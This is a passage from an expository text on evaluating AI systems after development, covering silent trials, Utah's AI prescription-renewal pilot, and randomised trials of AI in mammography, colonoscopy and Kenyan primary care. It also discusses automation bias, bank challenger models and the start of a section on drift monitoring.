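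Running a model on live data can reveal faults that don't show up in tests on stored records. An archive may list a blood test under the time a nurse took the sample, although the result reached the ward much later. Suppose a sepsis model, tested on the archive, raises an alarm before the first antibiotics in 70 of 100 cases, and each alarm depends on a blood result. If results take 90 minutes to arrive, and 25 of the alarms came less than 90 minutes before the antibiotics, only 45 would have been in time. Some fields are also empty when the model runs, such as a diagnosis code that clerks add after the patient goes home. Live cases also include the blurred scans and half-finished forms that researchers often remove from a dataset.

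Faults of this kind show up quickly. If the system failed to open 3% of mammograms, a clinic that takes 100 a day would see about 30 failures within two working weeks. Measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes far longer because it requires screening about 41,000 women. That would take this clinic about 410 working days, and it would then have to wait for the diagnoses.

### A children's hospital finds a coin flip

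*The silent trial*, by Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), describes an early example from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Their model predicted which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a build-up of urine, had an obstruction. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 during development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance.

The team traced the fall to differences in the infants' ages, which kidney was obstructed and the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients. The further sets were needed because silent-trial results become development data once a team uses them to repair the model. No infant's treatment depended on the model while its predictions were no better than chance.

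Few silent trials are this informative. In a scoping review of silent trials for medical AI, Tikhomirov and colleagues found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported AUROC or similar measures of technical performance, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against a ground truth established in the clinic. A hospital that skips this check may compare the model with the same unreliable billing codes that misled its developers.

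### What silence leaves out

A silent trial can't show how people respond to the system. A doctor might ignore a correct alarm because the previous ones were false, or accept a wrong one because the system is usually right. Measuring these effects requires trials in which staff use the system.

Ordinary care can also distort the count. Suppose the model predicts that a patient's heart will stop, and a nurse who can't see the prediction notices the same signs and gets help in time. The heart doesn't stop, so the log records a false alarm. A computer that only matches predictions to outcomes can't correct these errors, but reviewers can correct some of them by reading the patient's notes.

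Running the system silently also raises an ethical problem when it flags a collapsed lung that the radiologist missed, because withholding the flag to protect the trial puts the patient at risk. Before the trial, the team can arrange for someone outside the patient's care to check the most urgent flags once the radiologist has recorded a decision. That person can then warn the ward, and the radiologist's own reading stays in the log for comparison.

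### Challenger models in finance

Banks call the silent model a challenger and the model in use the champion. Both score every payment, but the bank acts only on the champion's scores. The comparison is fair in that both models score the same customers' payments on the same day, but the champion's decisions determine which outcomes the bank learns.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each model flags 5,000 of a million payments and that they agree on 3,000:

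| Flagged by | Payments | What happens | Frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3,000 | Refused | Unknown |
| Champion only | 2,000 | Refused | Unknown |
| Challenger only | 2,000 | Approved | 300 |

The challenger would have stopped 300 frauds that the champion let through. But if the 2,000 payments that only the champion flagged also contained 300 frauds, switching models would not stop any more fraud overall. To estimate how many they contained, the bank can ask the cardholders about a random sample of 200. If 12 turn out to be fraudulent, the 2,000 probably contained about 120 frauds, with a 95% interval of roughly 70 to 204. Even 204 is fewer than 300, so the challenger would still stop more fraud than the champion.

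To learn whether applicants the champion refused would have repaid, a lender has to accept some of them at random and wait a year or two. Running a challenger silently also can't show how criminals will adapt once it starts refusing their payments. Banks therefore often follow the silent period with a gradual switch, in which the new model decides for perhaps 1% of customers, then 10%, then half. Starting with a small share limits how many customers an early fault affects, and choosing those customers at random makes them comparable to the customers the old model still handles.

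The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has built a programme around this stage, called AI Live Testing. It proposed the programme in April 2025 for firms whose systems were ready for use but had stalled between prototype and release. In December 2025 it named the first participants, which included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, with the testing company Advai as technical partner. Their projects ranged from handling complaints to helping customers with debts and savings. The FCA advises participants while they test, but they remain responsible for following its rules. The announcement gave no error rates or pass marks, so it doesn't show how well any of the systems performed.

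### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has published much more about its handover. On 6 January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce announced in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) that a system from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived those requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

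A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or its label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

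The company's main earlier evidence came from 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug is a different task, so most of the evidence for this use had to come from the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out three phases:

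| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Other accounts differ. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a first phase of 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by a random sample of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives a 10% sample for phase two, but the signed text requires physicians to review everything in that phase. The confusion arises partly because the rules changed. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot was originally to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications advances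 separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval.

Counting prescriptions can overstate the evidence when several come from the same patient. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come straight back for a second or third prescription. If 250 prescriptions came from 125 patients with two each, and results for the same patient had a correlation of 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 167 independent cases. Counting by medication group is a clear improvement on one pooled total, which could consist almost entirely of blood pressure pills and still allow the system to renew blood thinners on its own. With ten groups at 250 each, physicians would have to check 2,500 prescriptions before every group advanced.

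### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first physician wanted more information, a second looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Reviewers considered 69% of the system's escalations appropriate and the other 31% overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, those percentages work out as follows:

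| System's decision | Reviewers' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First physician agreed | 655 |
| | Only the second agreed | 43 |
| | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Pass to a physician (280) | Appropriate | 193 |
| | Overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks because second physicians reviewed only the renewals that the first had objected to, not the 655 that the first had accepted, so their reviews could only raise the score. If second physicians objected to 9% of all renewals, as the first ones did, both would approve only about 85%. The score could therefore be 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on whether it counts renewals approved by both physicians, by the first, or by either.

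All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They also judged each renewal on the information that the system had gathered, so they couldn't easily spot something it had failed to ask about. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that a Surescripts record shows which drugs a patient collected, but may not show falling kidney function, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. If neither the system nor the reviewer knows that a patient's kidney function is falling, they will agree on the wrong decision.

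The memorandum defends the pilot partly by saying that its list of about 190 drugs excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it also says kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes requiring current laboratory results for three blood thinners and a diuretic also on the list. The office decided not to require health records because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and ask for a reason if they decline.

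That is a defensible compromise for a pilot, because pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew some prescriptions without full records. But it leaves open the main question of how often the missing information should have changed the decision. Following up a random sample of consenting patients through their full records would show this.

### What 250 clean cases would prove

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic judged that disagreements between its system and its clinicians posed no risk or, at most, minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not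 yet have robust evidence of benefits.

By the rule of three, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2% after 250 cases without one, or about 0.24% after 1,250. Across 100,000 renewals, those rates would mean 1,200 and 240 serious errors. These limits are too low if the count includes requests that the system passed to a physician, because it can't wrongly approve a request it passes on. At a 72% approval rate, only 180 of the first 250 cases test approvals, and the limit rises to about 1.7%.

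The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious escalations. The State of Utah, meanwhile, told the medical board in its slides for *Healthcare AI* that the system's caution was good. A less cautious version should start its count again, because it would approve some of the cases that this one sends to a physician, and the existing record of approvals provides the least evidence about those cases.

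### The doctors object

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. On 20 April it called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. It argued that every refill is a chance to adjust the dose, check for side effects and new interactions, and ask whether the drug still works. Patients who skip this review, it said, can stay on a poor treatment for years.

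The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician still approved every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The physician's approval is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it doesn't address what happens when physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance. The point about benchmarks is weaker than it sounds, because the signed agreement names what Doctronic must measure, including its rate of agreement with physicians, but sets no figure it must reach.

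The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, argued in a June letter to the board that agreement rates alone do not establish that a system is safe to use independently. It said evaluators should also check whether the system misses clinically important problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or does worse for some groups of patients. The College asked the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence, and warned of automation bias among clinicians.

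The College is right about agreement rates. Two systems that each disagree with physicians on 9% of renewals would get the same score, even if one asks for a blood test that most doctors would skip and the other continues a blood thinner in patients who have started to bleed. Doctronic's risk ratings partly distinguish such cases, but the company made those ratings itself, and they cover only disagreements that its physicians noticed.

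The objections have had some effect. The office started an independent review and set up a working group with the board. It removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. It also proposed deleting a clause in the company's terms of service that said Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

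### More pilots at the end of 2026

Seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in phase one. Its initial twelve-month term ended in October 2026, and continuing required a new decision by the office. Utah widened the programme before the pilot reached its later phases. In October it added three pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026).

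The acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the system diagnoses the condition and starts the treatment, but it covers only adults with milder acne and only treatments applied to the skin. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state announced outside evaluators along with the new pilots. The evaluators' job includes checking decision logs with patients' identities removed and trying to break the safeguards. Such checks are needed outside Utah too. *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, considers proving that the tools work a bigger obstacle than policy.

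### When to move to the next stage

Utah's later agreements set the thresholds in advance. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The acne pilot needs at least 95%, with no case in which the system ignored a rule requiring it to stop. Doctronic's 91% would fail both tests, but its 97% would pass the acne pilot's, so the threshold has to specify how a second opinion counts.

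A pass mark also needs checking against chance and human performance. Requiring more than 98% agreement on 250 renewals allows at most four disagreements, the same limit as the green zone in a bank's backtest. By chance, about 11% of systems with a true rate of disagreement with physicians of 1% would fail. If physicians disagree with one another on 9% of renewals, a competent physician would almost certainly fail. According to the state's slides, reviewers agree with Doctronic's system as often as with each other. Where that is true, a strict limit on serious errors, as judged by a panel, is a better requirement than near-perfect agreement.

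The reviewers should not work for the company whose system they judge. In the first stage of the acne pilot, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. This also prevents second opinions from being counted only when they help. Independent reviewers can still have automation bias, so some should record their own decision before they see the system's. Testers can also slip in cases with known errors to measure how often reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch only half, finding no serious errors in 250 cases rules out a serious error rate above 2.4%, rather than above 1.2%.

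Finally, a staged handover needs a way to return to an earlier phase. Doctronic's agreement, as signed, lets the state end the pilot at any time but names no event that returns it to an earlier phase. In the acne pilot, a severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and puts every case back under physician review. Such a rule works only if someone notices the event. Suppose a system handles 1,000 renewals a month, makes one serious error in every 1,000, and has 10% of them reviewed. Reviewers would find an error about once every ten months, by which time about ten patients would have received a bad prescription. With a 5% sample, about twenty patients would have. Reports from patients and pharmacists can reveal errors sooner, so the people running the pilot need to make reporting easy and decide beforehand which reports will stop the system.

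## Trials with clinicians and staff using the system

Utah's pilot measures agreement with physicians, but showing whether patients do better with a system requires comparing care with and without it. Breast screening shows why that comparison matters. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved early software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms, and clinics' use of it eventually cost more than an estimated $400 million a year. Yet *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* cites a study that found no evidence that the software significantly improved screening.

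### How an accurate system can fail to help

A doctor who already agrees with a system gains little from it, so most of the benefit has to come from cases where they disagree. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and a system is right in 900:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 740 | 60 |
| Doctor wrong | 160 | 40 |

If the doctor accepts half of the system's 160 corrections and abandons her own answer in half of the 60 cases where only she was right, she is right in 850 cases. If she accepts only 40 corrections and abandons 40 of her correct answers, she is right in 800, the same number as without the system, even though the system is more accurate than she is.

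*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with or without GPT-4, a model that is now old. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The trial did not test why the physicians gained so little. Sánchez suggests that the gain depends on how easily a user can check the output. A radiologist can recheck a marked spot on an image in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one.

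Advice can also come too late. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, considered having its AI assistant check each case as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and were uncomfortable changing it.

A randomised trial measures all these effects together. Because chance decides who gets the system, the groups should be alike in other ways, so a difference in outcomes too large to be chance can be attributed to the system and how people used it. A disappointing result doesn't show which step failed, so good trials also record what the system advised and what staff did next.

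### The MASAI trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, the largest randomised test of AI in breast screening. The trial took place in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual two readings, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the AI group, the system marked suspicious findings on the images and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it.

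The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This measure is unlikely to make a screening method look better than it is, because a missed cancer counts against the method whether or not anyone in the screening programme noticed it.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
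| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also needed 44% less screen-reading work.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, and Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, gives the same percentage. The count is correct, but the trial doesn't establish that AI caused a reduction, because the ratio between the two rates was 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. For 100,000 women, that is a range from about 62 fewer interval cancers to about 32 more.

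The trial does establish non-inferiority. The researchers had set a margin of 20%, so the top of the confidence interval had to stay below 1.20, and it did, narrowly. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the study to show superiority, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, calls the 12% difference nonsignificant. If the true rates were 1.55 and 1.76, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of showing a difference, eleven times as many as MASAI had.

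The same caution applies to the report of 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers, which is based on 43 cases compared with 59. If AI made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in seven.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (*p* = 0.031), but it is easy to misread because finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if no interval cancers are prevented. The AI group's sensitivity was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, it would still have been 78%.

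Doctors diagnosed about 7.9 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the other, although randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. Some of the extra diagnoses were probably cancers that ordinary screening would have found in a later round. Others may be overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman. MASAI covered a single round and did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so its results don't show how many were of each kind.

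The strongest reason to adopt the method is therefore that it reduces radiologists' workload. A country short of radiologists can have them do 44% less reading with no increase in false alarms, and there is good evidence that interval cancers will not rise by more than a fifth.

That evidence comes from four sites in one country, one make of mammography machine and one version of one product, Transpara 1.7.0. The researchers had no data on race or ethnicity. Results can differ when AI is used in other ways. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* notes that in another Swedish study, one radiologist working with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, whereas the increase in MASAI was 29%.

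Many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, calls this "a rather low bar", since it mostly means connecting the software to existing computer systems. But a region that installs a newer version of the software, or changes the score at which a second radiologist reads the images, is using a method that MASAI did not test.

### What went wrong without randomisation

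Germany's PRAIM study was more than four times as large as MASAI and much more varied. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women, 119 radiologists, 12 sites and five makes of machine. The software was updated ten times during the study. But the radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination.

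Their choices nearly ruined the comparison. The AI labelled some examinations "normal" in the worklist, and some radiologists read those in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest. The old software had useful features for suspicious cases, such as zooming in on all four images together. As a result, the group without AI got more than its share of difficult cases, and the researchers had to replace their original analysis plan. They gave more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the radiologists involved and the AI's label:

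| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction more than doubled the apparent gain in cancers found, to 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%). After it, the estimated recall rate was slightly lower rather than higher.

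Eisemann and colleagues concluded from several checks that their corrected results are unbiased. In one check, they tested for an effect where none should exist and found 0.8%, which is reassuring. However, the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check can't rule out a remaining bias more than half the size of the reported gain. MASAI, which was randomised, also found that radiologists detected more cancers with AI, and this is a better reason to believe that AI helped the German radiologists do so.

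More than half of the extra cancers found in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, which in some women would never become dangerous. The study did not yet have data on interval cancers, so it too leaves the question of overdiagnosis open.

### Diabetic eye screening without a clinician

Some systems give their result without a clinician reading the images, and a trial of one can resemble a test of a laboratory device. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Existing staff at ten primary care sites took the photographs after four hours of training, and the system decided which of 900 patients needed to see a specialist. An independent reading centre set the ground truth from better photographs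 and additional scans.

The system scored 87.2% for sensitivity and 90.7% for specificity, above the pass marks of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be a little below the pass mark. In an earlier laboratory test, an almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to less skilled photographers, a stricter ground truth and a less selective choice of patients, all of which a clinic should expect.

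The trial had no control group, so it showed that the system was accurate in ordinary clinics but not that it saved anyone's sight. A patient benefits only if she attends the screening and then gets treatment. A later randomised trial, ACCESS, tested the screening step. According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening to 100%.

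### A language model in Nairobi's clinics

A company study and a randomised trial have both tested Penda's assistant, AI Consult. It runs in the background while a clinician types up a visit. A green light means no concerns, a yellow light comes with advice, and a red light requires the clinician to read a warning before continuing. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have about three years of training and often work without a doctor.

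*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the group with AI, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. The share of patients who later said they were not feeling better was also lower in that group, at 3.8% compared with 4.3%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

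Staff of Penda and OpenAI wrote the study, but a bigger concern is that reviewers judged errors from the clinicians' notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and a visit with fuller notes can look better even if the patient gets the same care.

The randomised trial measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers rather than individual patients, because clinicians could apply what they had learned from the tool when treating later patients without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. A panel of physicians judged each case without knowing which group the clinician was in.

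Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. Because the direction of the result depends on this adjustment, it is weak evidence of either benefit or harm.

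The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from a tool that only gives advice. Later simulations suggested that detecting a modest change in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The notes did improve, as in the earlier study. The odds that reviewers considered the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher in the AI group.

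How clinicians responded to the red warnings may help to explain the result. Experts who reviewed 1,000 of the warnings rated about 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in about 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts judged 72% of these responses not clinically justified. Ignoring good advice may have harmed these patients more than accepting bad advice did.

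An average over 14 days can also miss rare benefits. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer says the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A few such cases would matter greatly to the families but hardly change a 2% failure rate. But without a comparison group, nobody can know how many such cases another clinician would have caught without the tool.

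### Saving doctors' time in China

Other trials measure how the clinic runs rather than patients' health. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot that interviews patients and writes a report for the specialist. The trial covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Consultations took 3.14 minutes on average when patients had used the chatbot by themselves and 4.41 minutes when they had not used it, a reduction of 28.7%. The reduction was about 24% after counting the time doctors spent on the reports. Patients spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so their total time went up.

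Doctors rated the chatbot's reports 3.69 out of 5 for coordinating care and the usual reports 1.73. The usual reports were easy to improve on because they gave only the patient's age and sex.

Tao and colleagues also checked whether doctors were copying the chatbot's conclusions. A computer could not reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had seen the chatbot's reports from notes by doctors who hadn't, which the researchers call compelling evidence against direct copying. It is some evidence, but the notes could look alike overall even if doctors copied a wrong diagnosis from the chatbot for a few patients. Finding those cases requires an experiment in which researchers know which advice was wrong.

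### Giving clinicians wrong advice

In one such experiment, which Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust. Of the next 40, the researchers made 12 wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that radiologists put in the correct category:

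| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

These figures show how strong automation bias can be, but not how much harm it does in a clinic. In the experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than in a usable product. Wrong advice lowered the very experienced group's accuracy by 36.8 points. If only one suggestion in 50 were wrong, the average loss across all mammograms would be about 0.7 points, which useful suggestions could easily offset. But radiologists might check a system less carefully if it were nearly always right.

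A missing warning can mislead people too. In another study, ten British screening radiologists read 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The sample was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result is worrying for any clinic that treats an unmarked image as safe.

Training doesn't reliably prevent wrong AI advice from misleading physicians. In a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately wrong advice from a language model in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who didn't. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. In a different experiment, identical wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came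 from AI.

### Colonoscopy after AI became routine

People who work with AI every day may also get worse at working without it. In colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI that highlights possible growths on the screen helps while it is running. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, it raised the share in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

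In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas in colonoscopies performed without AI. The doctors found them in 28.4% of these colonoscopies in the three months before AI came into routine use, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

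Loss of skill is one possible explanation, but the 1,443 procedures were not randomised, and the patients examined without AI after it was introduced may have differed from those examined before. Three months is also too short to tell whether a change lasts. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to use AI or not for several months, then have all of them work without it on similar patients.

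If the effect is real, it also complicates other trials. Researchers often compare doctors using AI with the same doctors working unaided. If months of AI use have made the doctors worse on their own, the comparison will exaggerate how much AI has improved care.

At Penda, clinicians' practice may have improved. The share of visits in the AI group that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the company's study. Korom and colleagues think that clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid the warning. Testing the same clinicians with the tool switched off would help to distinguish these explanations.

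### Whether explanations help people reject bad outputs

Developers often hope that an explanation will help users to notice when a system is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed written cases of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The change in their accuracy depended much more on the quality of the AI than on whether it came with a heat map:

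| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased AI model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model, and that improvement could have been due to chance. Yet the heat maps often highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have given the clinicians a reason to doubt the model.

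An overall accuracy figure can help users decide how far to trust a system in general, but it can't show them which outputs to reject because it is the same for every case. A confidence score for each case might help with that. In a 2020 experiment, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues asked members of the public to predict people's incomes with an AI's help. Participants who saw the AI's confidence relied on the AI more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their final predictions were no more accurate. People gain from such a score only if they know something the system doesn't, which is more likely for a radiologist than for a member of the public predicting incomes.

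Changing the order of work may be more useful. In PRAIM, when the AI rated an examination suspicious, radiologists still read it first without help, and the AI alerted them only if they had called it normal. They rejected slightly more than half of the 2,233 alerts they saw, so they weren't accepting them automatically. The 1,077 they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. It won't be clear whether they were right to reject the others until the women's later diagnoses are known.

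### Fraud analysts, loan officers and investors

In 2021, Sérgio Jesus and colleagues ran an experiment in which professional fraud analysts reviewed real transactions with and without help from a model already in use. The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw only the transaction data. Adding the model's risk score made them faster but less accurate. Adding an explanation of the score, produced by SHAP or either of two similar methods, recovered only some of the lost accuracy. In 2022, a team led by Kasun Amarasinghe repeated the work under more realistic conditions and found no evidence that the explanations helped.

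Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar ran a randomised trial at a Colombian bank that lends to small businesses. They reported in 2013 that giving loan committees a credit score made them more productive, reduced the need for managers to step in and made lending more profitable. Committees also worked harder when they only expected to receive a score, perhaps because it would expose a careless decision. Testing the score's accuracy could not have revealed that benefit. The score was a conventional statistical one, so the result may not apply to a language model that drafts the whole credit assessment.

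In a well-known 2019 study, Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi examined how investors, rather than their advisers, used an automated portfolio tool at an Indian brokerage. Investors who had held fewer than five stocks spread their money more widely after adopting the tool and got better results. Those who had held more than ten traded more and, on average, gained nothing. The investors chose whether to adopt the tool, so the study has the same weakness as PRAIM.

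There is much less public evidence from finance than from medicine. These financial studies all predate current AI systems, and none is nearly as large as MASAI or follows customers for years to count the harm from wrong decisions. Firms may have run such tests without publishing them. A payments company can randomise millions of customers in a week, but it has commercial reasons to keep the results private, whereas leading medical journals refuse trials that researchers did not register in advance.

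A bank can run its own trial with the methods used in medicine. It could randomly assign half of its fraud analysts to see the model's scores, and mix into both groups' cases some past frauds that the model had given low scores. If the analysts who see the scores approve more of those frauds than the others do, the difference is a measure of automation bias. The bank can then weigh those additional missed frauds against the frauds that the scores helped to catch and the honest payments that analysts no longer block.

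## Checking performance after release

MASAI enrolled its last women in December 2022, so a clinic that relies on its results four years later assumes that nothing important has changed. Drift can make that assumption false even if the trial was perfect. Drift is any change over time in a system's inputs, in outcomes or in the relation between them that can degrade the system's performance. Periodic local validation would eventually reveal drift, while monitoring is meant to reveal it before it affects many people.

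### How good results go out of date

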